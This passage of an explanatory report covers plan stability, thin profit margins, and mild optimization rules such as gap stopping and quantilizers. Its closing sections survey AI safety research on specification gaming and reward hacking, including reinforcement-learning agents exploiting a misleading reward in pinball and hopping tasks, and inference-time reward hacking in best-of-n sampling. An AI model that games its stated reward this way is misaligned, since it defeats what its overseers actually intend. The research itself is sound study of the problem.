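Here δ is the extra cost the company accepts, as a fraction, such as 0.01 for 1 percent. The table shows the cheapest plan for each number of drivers with a new route. A driver cannot change routes alone, because another driver must take over the old route.

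| Drivers with a new route | Plan | Daily cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old plan | $1,030 | 3.0% |
| 2 | A and B swap | $1,008 | 0.8% |
| 3 | A to 2, B to 3, C to 1 | $1,005 | 0.5% |
| 4 | A to 2, B to 3, C to 4, D to 1 | $1,000 | 0% |

With a 1 percent cap, the company may spend up to $1,010, and the plan with the fewest changes is the swap between A and B. With a 0.5 percent cap, the plan has three new routes, and with a 3 percent cap, the company keeps the old plan.

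If the penalty were below $4 per driver, the company would choose the optimum. Between $4 and $11 it would choose the swap, and above $11 it would keep the old plan. No penalty leads to the plan with three new routes, because one of the other plans always has a lower total. Managers can find such plans with the cost cap, which they can set without putting a price on a change.

A penalty makes more sense when the company knows what a change costs. If a driver on an unfamiliar route loses 20 minutes on the first day, at $30 an hour, each change costs $10. On that day the optimal plan costs $1,040, the old plan $1,030 and the swap $1,028. The optimal plan is the most expensive of the four, and the best choice is the swap, which is 0.8 percent worse in the model.

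The cap also depends on how close the solver gets to z*. If its first run stops with a 2 percent gap, a cap 1 percent above the incumbent can allow plans about 3 percent above the optimum.

### Military and industrial planning

Brown and colleagues list lack of persistence among the most common complaints they heard about optimization. For the Coast Guard, they capped transit time at 570 hours and minimized a weighted count of schedule changes. Replacing a patrol with something else counted as 10, exchanging maintenance for training counted as 1, and changes to the *Sanibel* counted as 0 because its schedule had to change anyway. The revised problem took about a third as long to solve as the original.

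The U.S. Navy's model for assigning submarines to berths at its base in Point Loma, California, penalized changes to the existing assignments. Berths differ in the services they can provide, so without this penalty the model might move submarines every day for slightly better service. Each move takes time and interrupts the work on board. The model measured change by the Hamming distance between the existing and new assignments, which counts the differences between them.

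Planners at Kellogg, the cereal company, solved a 20-week production model every Sunday morning. They fixed most of the coming week's decisions, because the ingredients and packaging were already arranged, and parts of later weeks where materials took longer to arrive.

Managers found Kellogg's 18-month model "nervous". When planners changed distant demand forecasts for only a few products, the model moved production between months, plants and products. Kellogg instead optimized months 1 to 5, fixed month 1, optimized months 2 to 6, and so on. Because the resulting plans ignore demand peaks more than five months away, they can be worse than the optimum if the forecasts are right. Brown and colleagues report that managers liked the plans, and that five months is about as long as the products should stay in storage.

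### Repairing a plan or starting again

Universities face a similar problem when more students enroll than a room can hold, or when a room becomes unavailable after the timetable is published. Rebuilding the timetable could move hundreds of classes that were unaffected. The minimal perturbation problem is to fix the faults with as few other changes as possible.

Phillips, Walker and colleagues at the University of Auckland use integer programming to repair each fault in a timetable, searching as small a part of the timetable as possible. Suppose a class has grown to 90 students and its room holds 80. The solver might first look for a free room at the same hour, then for a swap with another class at that hour, and only then for changes at other hours. Because integer programming is exact, the solver can prove that a small part of the timetable contains no repair before it searches a larger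 one. Small searches are also fast, but repairing faults one at a time may require more changes in total than repairing them together.

In automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, *Plan stability* (2006), by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, compared repairing plans that no longer fitted the situation with starting again. Repair produced new plans faster and with fewer revisions, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). But a fast repair may change more of the plan than necessary. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* introduced what it describes as the first method guaranteed to find the plan closest to the old one, by translating the repair into another planning problem.

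Some planning researchers think a new plan should respect the commitments people have made rather than resemble the old plan. By that standard, changing a step nobody has prepared for does no harm, while moving one appointment with an outside contractor may be very disruptive. Weighting the changes, as the Coast Guard does, is a way to combine the two views.

### What stability costs a railway

A trade-off curve shows how much costs rise as a plan is made more stable. Researchers draw one by solving the same problem many times with different limits on the number of changes. Van der Knaap, van Oort and colleagues (2025) did this for the railways between Leiden, The Hague, Rotterdam and Utrecht in *Multi-period line planning for varying railway passenger demand with asymmetric lines*. Their model sets how often trains run and where they stop in the morning peak, at midday and in the afternoon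 peak. A change means that a line's frequency, or whether it stops at a station, differs from one period to the next. These changes are planned, but passengers still have to keep track of them.

The model minimizes generalized journey time, which is travel time plus waiting and changing trains, both converted into equivalent minutes. The table gives results for lines that run the same way in both directions.

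| Changes during the day | Journey time, million minutes | Above the plan with 40 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.74 | 22.1% |
| 10 | 5.86 | 6.1% |
| 20 | 5.63 | 2.0% |
| 24 | 5.58 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 5.53 | 0.1% |
| 40 | 5.52 | 0% |

The first changes cut journey time the most. Most of the 22 percent comes from the limit on train-kilometers rather than from keeping the plan stable. The model allows only half as many train-kilometers at midday as in the peaks, so a plan that never changes has to run the midday number of trains in the peaks too. The first 24 changes all adjust frequencies. The other 16 adjust stops and together cut journey time by 1 percent, and the last ten of them cut it by only 0.1 percent.

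Van der Knaap and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent cut in journey time raises revenue by about 0.81 percent. For the Dutch operator NS, which had revenue of €2.9 billion in 2023, the 16 changes to stops would then be worth about €22 million a year, including about €2.5 million from the last ten. Both figures assume that the whole country would respond like this region, and neither accounts for passengers whose train no longer stops at their station at noon. The plan with 40 changes may be up to 4.6 percent from the optimum, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

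### Recovering from a disruption

Airlines have much less time to weigh changes. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies et al., 2026), a collaboration between Google and Lufthansa, explains how one problem leads to others. If an airline moves many passengers to a later flight, it may need a larger aircraft, which may need a different crew.

Recovery models therefore often penalize changes to the schedule. In *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026), the penalty for swapping aircraft depends on how many flights an aircraft operates that were not assigned to it. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) penalizes four kinds of change at a railway station. Canceling a train carries by far the largest penalty, followed by delaying it, moving it to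 another platform and changing its path through the station, which roughly matches how much passengers notice each change.

Researchers from KLM and Utrecht University (de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of stability more directly in *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*, testing a recovery method on KLM's European flights. Penalizing each changed aircraft or crew assignment greatly reduced the number of changes but raised the cost. They think the increase may be worthwhile.

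They also replaced their usual cost model, which includes missed connections, with one that penalizes only delays. The table gives averages for days with many delayed flights, with both plans' costs calculated under the usual model.

| | Usual cost model | Punctuality model |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flights | 44.1 | 26.6 |
| Flights delayed by more than 15 minutes | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Missed passenger connections | 44.5 | 61.5 |
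| Passenger-related cost | Baseline | +15.3% |
| Total cost | Baseline | +0.2% |

The total includes the cost of operating the whole European network for up to three days, so 0.2 percent is a substantial sum. For that money, KLM would have 17 fewer delayed flights but about 17 more failed connections. Having fewer delayed flights would spare ground staff, crews and airports some rearranging.

In another of their tests, a MIP solver reassigned aircraft using a model that left out crews, with an average gap of 0.03 percent. On aircraft alone, its plans cost 1.45 percent less than a simple rule that lets delays run through the schedule, and KLM's local search saved 1.22 percent. But when the simple rule then repaired the crew schedules, the solver's combined plans cost 0.7 percent more than using the rule for everything, and delayed 108 flights instead of 42. Local search on aircraft and crews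 together saved 1.25 percent and took 16 seconds, while the MIP approach took 19 minutes.

### When stability locks in a bad plan

With a stability penalty, a company may never leave a bad plan. In the delivery example, suppose a new route costs a driver a one-time $12 in lost time, and the closure lasts 30 working days. Every morning the company solves the model with a penalty of $12 per new route. The swap between A and B totals $1,032 including the penalty, and the old plan totals $1,030, so the company keeps the old plan each day and spends $30,900 in all. If it had adopted the optimal plan on the first day, it would have spent $30,048, including the drivers' lost time.

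The penalty is wrong because it counts a one-time cost in full against one day's saving. Spread over 30 days, the $12 becomes 40 cents a day, and the model returns the optimal plan.

A cost cap can also fail by letting costs drift upward. If the company allows each month's plan to cost 1 percent more than the previous month's, after a year it may be paying almost 13 percent more than it needs to. Measuring the cap against a newly calculated optimum prevents this drift. This requires running the optimizer each time without the stability restrictions, which also shows managers how much stability costs.

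Periodic full re-optimization answers the objection more thoroughly. UPS does this when its planners redesign the base routes. Kellogg's method does something similar every week, since each week's plan stays largely open until shortly before production starts.

The U.S. Army re-optimized its plan to close 28 installations and reorganize 13 others both with and without stability limits. In 1995 it ran its model without them and found that spending $100 million earlier would save an additional $233 million. Congress approved the change. When the installations later sent in new cost estimates that exceeded the yearly budgets, the Army ran the model again with limits. It held environmental spending fixed and let large construction budgets change by at most 10 percent, but let large operating budgets fall by up to 80 percent or rise by up to 150 percent. If the Army had applied these limits from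 the start, it might have missed much of the $233 million.

Whether a 1 percent improvement is worth having depends on how long the plan will last. For a company with $1 billion a year in routing costs, 1 percent is about $190,000 a week. If the better plan gives 5,000 drivers new routes and each loses $45 worth of time, the switch costs $225,000. The company loses about $35,000 if it replaces the plan after one week, and gains about $540,000 if it keeps the plan for four weeks.

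## Thin profit margins and the competitive weight of one percent

A company that keeps only a few cents of each dollar of sales as profit can raise that profit a lot by cutting its costs a little. A planner who stops 1 percent short of the best answer may therefore worry that a rival with better plans will put the company out of business.

### From lower costs to higher profit

The operating margin m is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. A company with revenue of $100 and a margin of 4 percent has costs of $96 and a profit of $4. If it cuts its costs by 1 percent, it saves 96 cents, and its profit rises by 24 percent. In general, a 1 percent cut in total cost raises profit by

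(1 − m)/m percent.

An optimizer usually controls only part of the total cost. If that part is a share s, cutting it by 1 percent raises profit by

s · (1 − m)/m percent.

At a margin of 4 percent and a share of 10 percent, profit rises by 2.4 percent. The formula gives very large percentages when the margin is close to zero, because it divides by profit. At a margin of 0.2 percent, a 1 percent cut in total cost multiplies profit by six, although the company saves only $1 for every $100 of revenue.

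### Margins in 2025 and 2026

IATA, the global airline trade association, forecast that airlines would earn a net margin (after interest and tax) of 3.9 percent in 2026 (IATA, 2025). War in the Middle East then raised the price of jet fuel, and IATA's *Middle East Disruptions High Fuel Prices Halve Airline Industry Profitability* (2026) lowered the forecast to 2.0 percent. The forecast operating margin is 4.1 percent, or $48 billion on revenue of $1.165 trillion. Cutting operating costs by one percent would save $11.2 billion and raise operating profit by 23 percent.

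Labor costs airlines $271 billion across all staff. If crews account for half of that, they make up 12 percent of operating costs, and a 1 percent cut in crew costs would raise operating profit by 2.8 percent. Large U.S. fleets could not save a full 1 percent through better pairings alone. IATA expects the fuel bill to rise by $98 billion over the same year, about 72 times the saving from a 1 percent cut in crew costs.

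According to dpa-AFX's *UPS Q3 Profit Declines, Sees Sequential Growth In Q4; Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026), UPS forecasts an operating profit of $8.75 billion on revenue of $92.6 billion for 2026. That is a margin of 9.4 percent, excluding one-off charges. Its U.S. parcel business had a margin of about 7 percent in the third quarter, based on figures in Asianet Newsable's *UPS Raises 2026 Outlook Amid Better-Than-Expected Q3 Report* (2026). If UPS's routes average 60 miles, shortening them by 1 percent would save about $30 million a year, or 0.3 percent of profit, based on the company's own decade-old estimate of what a mile is worth. Under the same assumptions, driving the routes makes up about 3.6 percent of all costs.

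U.S. truckload and refrigerated carriers had average operating margins below 1 percent in 2025, according to ATRI (2026), the trucking industry's research institute. Tank carriers averaged 4 percent and flatbed carriers lost 0.5 percent. The average truck cost $2.336 a mile to run. Driver pay and benefits made up $1.028 of that, repairs 21.5 cents and tires 5 cents (Lockridge, 2026, *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession*). Together with fuel, at 48 cents, they made up 76 percent of the total.

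A truckload carrier can look for loads that reduce empty driving, though it can't do much to shorten the trip between a customer's factory and the customer's warehouse. If 15 percent of the carrier's miles are empty and its drivers earn the same pay for them as for loaded miles, empty driving accounts for about 11 percent of its costs. At a profit margin of 1 percent, cutting empty miles by 1 percent then raises profit by about 11 percent.

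Grocery stores kept 2.1 percent of sales as profit in 2025, according to *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* (Markenson, 2026). The previous report from FMI, the industry's trade association, put the figure at 1.7 percent (FMI, 2025). Most of a grocer's costs are for goods and staff. If trucking goods to the stores makes up 3 percent of costs, cutting that cost by 1 percent raises profit by 1.4 percent, or somewhat less if the 2.1 percent is measured after tax.

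| | Margin | Profit gain from a 1% cut in all costs | Optimized activity and its share of costs | Profit gain from a 1% cut in that activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 2026 forecast | 4.1% | 23% | Crews, 12% (assumed) | 2.8% |
| UPS, 2026 forecast | 9.4% | 9.6% | Driving delivery routes, 3.6% (estimated) | 0.3% |
| Truckload carrier, 2025 | 1% | 99% | Empty miles, 11% (assumed) | 11% |
| Grocery stores, 2025 | 2.1% | 47% | Deliveries to stores, 3% (assumed) | 1.4% |

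The last column still assumes that better planning can cut the activity's cost by 1 percent. If it can cut the cost by only 0.1 percent, each gain is a tenth as large.

In the year to May 2026, FedEx saved more than its goal of $1 billion through a restructuring program, on total costs of about $89 billion, according to FedEx (2026). A saving of $1 billion, or about 1 percent of costs, would have raised the previous year's adjusted operating profit of $6.12 billion by 16 percent if nothing else had changed. But wages, trade policy and a weaker freight business worked against the savings. Profit rose by 8 percent, no faster than revenue, and the adjusted margin stayed at 7.0 percent. Without freight, which FedEx has since spun off, the adjusted margin rose by 0.6 points to 7.7 percent, according to FedEx's *Earnings Transcript Q4FY26* (2026).

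### Would less exact rivals go out of business?

Suppose two airlines each have revenue of $100 and costs of $98. One cuts its total costs by 1 percent and lowers its fares by the same 98 cents. The other has to match the fares to keep its passengers, so its profit falls from $2 to $1.02. A second round would leave it with almost no profit, and a third would cause losses. If the first airline saved only 1 percent of its crew costs each time, it would need about 17 rounds to eliminate its rival's profit, assuming the rival copied none of the savings.

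Optimization methods are often easy to copy. American Airlines sold its crew-pairing program to 10 major airlines, and Google published the scoring formula behind its data-center gains. Competitors that buy their optimizers from the same vendor get roughly the same savings.

Once everyone has the saving, much of it goes to customers. IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026) compares yearly changes in airlines' costs and revenues per unit of capacity from 1991 to 2025. When costs changed by one cent, revenue changed by about 0.9 cents in the same direction. If this held for a saving that reached every airline, they would keep about a tenth of it, and the 1 percent cut in all costs would raise the industry's profit by roughly 2 percent instead of 23. This is a rough guide, because it is a correlation over a period with several large shocks. It also applies to the industry as a whole,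 and a single airline that finds a saving keeps most of it until its rivals catch up.

The argument about competition doesn't apply to power system operators. PJM is the only operator of its grid, so if it accepts a looser gap tolerance, its customers pay more for power but no competitor takes its place.

Even where companies compete, prices and customers can matter more than small differences in cost. In October, UPS raised its 2026 profit forecast by $100 million, more than three times what shortening its routes by 1 percent would save. BNN Bloomberg's *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) attributes the strong quarter behind the increase to more high-margin international air shipments and fewer low-margin deliveries for Amazon.

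IATA, which represents airlines, argues that "cost leadership alone is no longer sufficient". It expects network carriers in North America to cope better with weak domestic demand than low-cost airlines, which have fewer premium seats to sell. It also describes large cash reserves as inefficient in a narrow sense but vital in a crisis, and expects airlines to keep extra staff in case of disruptions. IATA has an interest in stressing how hard the business is, but its members make these choices even though they cost money.

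### How long less efficient companies survive

Companies in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which would not happen if a 1 percent disadvantage were fatal. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical U.S. manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio was more than five to one. Some of the difference reflects prices and data errors, but plants' rankings also persist from year to year.

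Less productive plants close more often, so costs matter for survival. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied U.S. plants that made simple products such as concrete, bread and cardboard boxes, and separated each plant's efficiency from the demand for its output. Both affected survival, but demand had the larger effect. A concrete plant with loyal builders nearby can outlast a more efficient one with few customers.

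Trucking also has lasting cost differences. Truckload fleets with 26 to 100 trucks paid 3.1 cents a mile more in insurance premiums in 2025 than fleets with over 1,000, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). That difference, down from 4.8 cents the year before, is 1.3 percent of the average cost of running a truck. Smaller fleets can offset some of this. Those with fewer than 26 trucks often buy used ones, and when Yellow, one of the largest carriers of smaller shipments, closed, thousands of its trucks went to auction at a discount. Still, the largest fleets had healthy margins in 2025 and most others did not.

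Losses don't force companies out quickly either. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the truckload sector had an average operating margin of −2.3 percent in 2024 and that bankruptcies rose. But CDLLife's *Fuel costs down but trucking ‘severely squeezed’ by low rates* reports that trucking capacity fell by only 2.2 percent that year. In 2025 carriers cut their fleets by another 2.4 percent and had no drivers for a tenth of the remaining trucks, and truckload margins returned to just above zero. These averages come from carriers that answered a survey, so they may leave out some that closed.

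A company that already owns its trucks or aircraft can keep operating as long as its revenue covers fuel, wages and other running costs. Airlines are an extreme case. IATA expects them to earn 4.3 percent on invested capital in 2026, about half of the 8.5 percent that this capital costs, and they fell short in 2025 too. According to an IATA comment in CAPA's *IATA* (2026), the industry has never had a net margin above 5 percent. An airline can therefore survive for years on returns that would not justify starting it. A heavily indebted company has less time, and if it is already close to default, even a small extra loss could push it into default.

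### Contests that a tiny lead decides

Small leads in speed matter in financial trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two securities that follow the same U.S. stock index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves first, the fastest trader can buy or sell the other at its old price, and slower traders get nothing. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each one stayed about the same. The company Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that shortened the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

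Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured such races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about half the smallest price step. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated races like these are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

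A lead of a few microseconds is decisive because the exchange processes orders strictly by arrival time, the securities are identical whoever sells them, and the winner takes the whole profit. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together at a single price, which would remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster. Europe's daily power auction already works this way, so arriving a millisecond before another order gains nothing if both arrive before noon.

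In a tender, a small cost advantage can also win the whole contract. As an invented example, suppose that serving a customer would cost carrier P $9.8 million a year and carrier Q 1 percent more. If both add 2 percent for profit, P bids $9,996,000 and wins by about $100,000. But if Q adds only 0.9 percent, it wins and still makes $89,000. A 1 percent cost advantage is decisive only if the bidders have already cut their profit to the minimum and the customer chooses on price alone. Real tenders are difficult to use as evidence because bidders rarely publish their costs, and a narrow win may only mean that the winner accepted less profit.

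Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings with 10 percent less error than its own system. In 2009 two teams reached the same score on the final test, and the prize went to the one that had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. Netflix never used the full winning system. Its engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations* that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of deploying it.

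## What mild optimization would give up in these cases

Netflix decided that a little more accuracy wasn't worth the work of deploying it. A mild optimizer would instead follow a rule that limits how hard it searches, however much the next improvement is worth. The resulting plan can be anywhere from as good as the best one to several times worse.

### Three mild rules

Suppose a planner wants the cheapest plan. Call its cost z*, and let g be a gap such as 1 percent.

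Gap stopping means running a solver until the optimality gap is at most g, then using the incumbent, the best solution found so far. Its objective value exceeds the optimum z* by at most about g, and often by much less.

Random choice within the gap picks one plan, with equal probability, from all those that cost no more than (1 + g) · z*. This usually costs more than gap stopping. Suppose each of 100 vans could take a detour that adds 0.1 percent to the company's total cost. With a gap of 1 percent, up to ten vans can take their detours. More than 17 trillion plans have ten detours and only one has none, so on average a randomly chosen plan has 9.9 detours and costs 0.99 percent more than the best one. The rule doesn't save computing time either, since the planner must know z* to tell which plans qualify.

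Quantilizing requires a trusted source of plans, such as those that experienced people make. The system ranks the source's plans by the stated objective and picks at random from the best fraction q. For example, it could draw 1,000 plans from the source and, with q = 0.01, choose one of the ten best at random. With q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches zero it picks the best plan the source could produce.

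### Taylor's bound

Quantilizing limits the harm that the stated objective leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Because the quantilizer draws only from a fraction q of the source's plans, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. If the hidden harm h(a) is never negative, then

sum of Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · sum of D(a) · h(a).

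A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. For example, if one in 10,000 of the drivers' own routes passes a school just as classes end, at most one in 1,000 of a 0.1-quantilizer's routes will. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. Neither of the other two rules has such a limit, since every plan within 1 percent of the best might pass the school.

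The bound on harm is weaker if plans can also have hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it rises by (1/q − 1) · c if those benefits can be worth up to c. Suppose nine tenths of drivers' routes each save $20 in unrecorded parking time and the other tenth each cause $180 of unrecorded harm, so the hidden effects average zero. If the harmful routes have the best recorded costs, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose only those and cause $180 of harm every time.

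The rule must also apply to whole plans. If a system chose each of 150 stops separately with q = 0.5, each choice could double the probability of a bad route, and together they could multiply it by as much as 2^150, or about 10^45.

### A route of 150 random stops

A van must visit 150 stops scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1. Two random points in the square are 0.52 apart on average, so visiting the stops in random order gives a route about 78 long. The shortest route is about 9.

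Random orders are all about equally bad, because each has 150 legs and the long and short ones largely cancel out. Most have a total length within 3 of the average, and the best one in a thousand is still roughly 70 long. The table applies the three rules to this problem.

| Rule | Length of the route | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a 1% gap | At most 9.09 | At most 1% |
| Choose at random within a 1% gap | Slightly under 9.09 | Almost 1% |
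| Quantilize random orders with q = 0.001 | About 70 | Over 600% |

A smaller q would not solve the quantilizer's problem. The stops can be ordered in about 10^260 ways. Even if 10^50 of those orders came within 1 percent of the best, they would make up only one in 10^210. With a q that small, Taylor's bound would allow 10^210 times the source's expected harm, so it would offer no protection.

Experienced drivers are a much better source. In the Amazon data, their routes averaged 204 minutes of driving, compared with 181 for the shortest routes. Suppose many such drivers planned the same route, and their times followed a bell curve around 204 minutes with a standard deviation of 6 minutes (an invented figure). The best tenth would average about 193 minutes and the best hundredth about 188. A 0.1-quantilizer would therefore average 7 percent more driving time than the shortest route and a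 0.01-quantilizer 4 percent more, compared with 13 percent more for the average driver. Some of the remaining extra driving may have saved time at the stops.

A company has only one driver's route for each day's list of stops, so it would need software that generates many routes like those its drivers take. The winners of Amazon's contest built something close to this, though they tuned it to predict a single route. The generated routes would be the trusted source, and any mistakes in them would weaken the bound's connection to what real drivers do.

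Moore and colleagues trained a radiotherapy model on the best tenth of the RTOG 0126 plans, so it uses clinicians' work much as a 0.1-quantilizer would. Their new plans for 30 patients did slightly better than the model predicted, so imitating the best tenth still gave up a little.

### What stopping at 1 percent would cost

Gap stopping is the easiest of the three rules to evaluate because many planners already use it. The table shows what they would lose by stopping at a 1 percent gap. The sums are upper limits where the current gap is known or assumed to be small, and "no figure" marks cases without the necessary data.

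| Case | Gap accepted now | Further loss from stopping at 1% | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crews, $3 billion a year | No figure | Up to $30 million a year | The airline, though some of the money goes to crews as extra pay |
| PJM's day-ahead market | 0.1% | Up to about $400 million a year | Electricity buyers, and owners of plants left off |
| Europe's day-ahead auction | No figure, because a time limit ends the run | Up to €118 million a day | Buyers and sellers whose orders fail |
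| UPS routes | No figure, because ORION has no bound | No figure, but each 1% of extra distance costs about $30 million a year | UPS |
| Data centers, $40 billion a year on ordinary servers | No figure | No figure, but each 1% of capacity costs $400 million a year | The cloud company |
| U.S. kidney exchange | Zero in most runs of programs that match exactly | None in runs of under 100 equally weighted transplants, and at most 8 transplants a year nationwide | Patients who wait longer or never get a kidney |
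| Radiotherapy | 3% on goals that the Erasmus software relaxes | No figure, but a 1% higher rectal dose would mean about 3 more complications among 219 patients | Patients |

PJM's figure is 1 percent of its yearly energy bill, so it is only a rough ceiling, like the earlier estimate for 0.1 percent.

Europe's power auction measures its optimality gap on economic surplus, and 1 percent of that surplus is almost 30 percent of what the traded power would cost at €80 per megawatt-hour. An AI developer who made stopping within 1 percent of the optimum the rule for every task would therefore give up very different amounts from task to task, depending on what each objective included.

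### The case that mild optimization is cheap

Most companies that use solvers already optimize mildly, because solvers by default stop before the optimality gap reaches zero. An AI system that stopped at the same tolerance would give up nothing these companies currently have. MISO accepts a 0.1 percent gap, UPS keeps ORION's routes close to familiar ones, and Erasmus deliberately relaxes its dose goals.

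The last fraction of a percent of optimality is often smaller than the losses from airline disruptions or from kidney matches that fail before surgery. A planner may get better results by accepting a slightly worse plan and spending the effort saved on better data.

### Objections to the argument from practice

Companies have shown that they can tolerate gaps of 0.1 percent or less, but this is little evidence that they could tolerate 1 percent. CAISO estimated that tightening its tolerance saved $25 million a year, and ERCOT's tolerance is now 100,000 times stricter than 1 percent. When companies accept larger losses, for example by choosing a familiar route over a shorter one, they usually get something they value in return, so these choices don't show that they would accept the same loss without that benefit.

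A more basic problem is that a solver stopped at a 1 percent gap has still searched hard for an extreme. In the random-stops example, it returns a route no longer than 9.09, when almost every order is longer than 65. If the objective leaves out something important, that route is likely to do almost as badly on it as the best route would. Stopping at a 1 percent gap, or choosing at random among the plans within it, can avoid a hidden harm only if some plan without the harm is within 1 percent of the best. When UPS's first software produced routes that drivers couldn't use, stopping the search slightly sooner would probably have produced other unusable routes.

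The rule gives up little in these cases, for much the same reason that it offers little protection. UPS solved its problem by penalizing unfamiliar routes in the objective. That also kept the software close to a trusted source, but the method carries no general guarantee. Carey proves that a system which picks the single best plan by a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human examples can do arbitrarily badly on whatever the reward omits. The danger is small for a delivery route because a driver can ignore the software and the worst outcome is limited. It would be greater for a system that could choose from a much wider range of actions without anyone checking them.

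Quantilizing also has a practical weakness. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, points out that lowering the setting q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A company that judged q by monthly savings would have a reason to keep lowering it.

### Tests of quantilizers and similar rules

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose stated reward was deliberately misleading. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward rather than for moving and staying upright. The third was a pinball game in which the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true objective penalized. The quantilizers learned by imitating the recordings of human play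 with the highest stated rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, got high stated rewards but did badly on the true objective in all three tasks. The quantilizers did better on the true objective each time. Compared with plain imitation of all the recordings, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied in theory. These are small tests with simple networks, and they show that a trained quantilizer can fall short of the mathematical ideal.

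Earlier theoretical work reached a similar view of the trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) concludes that a quantilizing agent may give up a lot of observed reward while often getting more true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping point for training that guarantees the true reward has not started to fall, given a limit on how much the stated and true rewards differ. Stopping there always loses stated reward, and may also lose true reward if the stated reward was accurate enough to justify going further.

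In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. Selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before, so Taylor's bound holds with q = 1/n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that as n grows, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises throughout, any limit on n gives up some true quality. If it rises and then falls, a limit at the peak gives up none. It can also fall steadily, or fall and then rise.

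Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer version that picks among the n answers at random, favoring those with higher scores. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting where true quality peaks, and they report that it gives a better trade-off than ordinary best-of-n with little computation. It needs a sample of answers for which both the score and the true quality are known. A delivery company could collect similar data by comparing the computed length of its routes with the hours drivers took, to find the point where shorter planned routes stop saving time.

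Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic. DeepMind expects quantilizers and satisficers, which accept the first option above a threshold, to have a "significant performance cost" because they restrict all of a system's planning, and doesn't expect them to be cost-effective. The paper doesn't measure this loss, and it acknowledges that most ways of limiting optimization are untested in frontier AI systems. The exception is training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and rewards steps a human overseer approves of. The random-stops example supports DeepMind's expectation when the trusted source is poor. With experienced people as the source, the loss could be a few percent, and the system could still improve on what those people do now.

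### Safety programs for grids and supply chains

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program at the British government research agency ARIA, aims to attach mathematical guarantees of safety to what AI systems produce. Its possible demonstration areas include energy grid balancing and supply chain management. This is a different kind of restraint from mild optimization. A guarantee that a schedule won't overload a power line works like a constraint in a grid operator's model, and the system can search as hard as possible among the schedules that satisfy it. The operator gives up whatever the excluded schedules would have saved.

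One of the funded projects, at Oxford, uses groups of AI agents that learn together to coordinate flexible devices on Britain's grid. The University of Oxford (2025) presented it as a way to cut emissions, lower bills and give grid operators the confidence to use such systems. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a 2026 method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. For another project, SAILS, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and are building tools to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

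ARIA has since moved the program's focus to cybersecurity, saying AI capabilities had advanced faster than it projected. It dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as grids and logistics, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

If such guarantees become available, they could be worth more to a grid than a tighter gap tolerance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* reports that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. Operators keep extra fossil fuel plants ready because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. Better information could let them reduce this reserve safely, whereas solving to a zero gap would only find the cheapest way to provide the reserve they already require.
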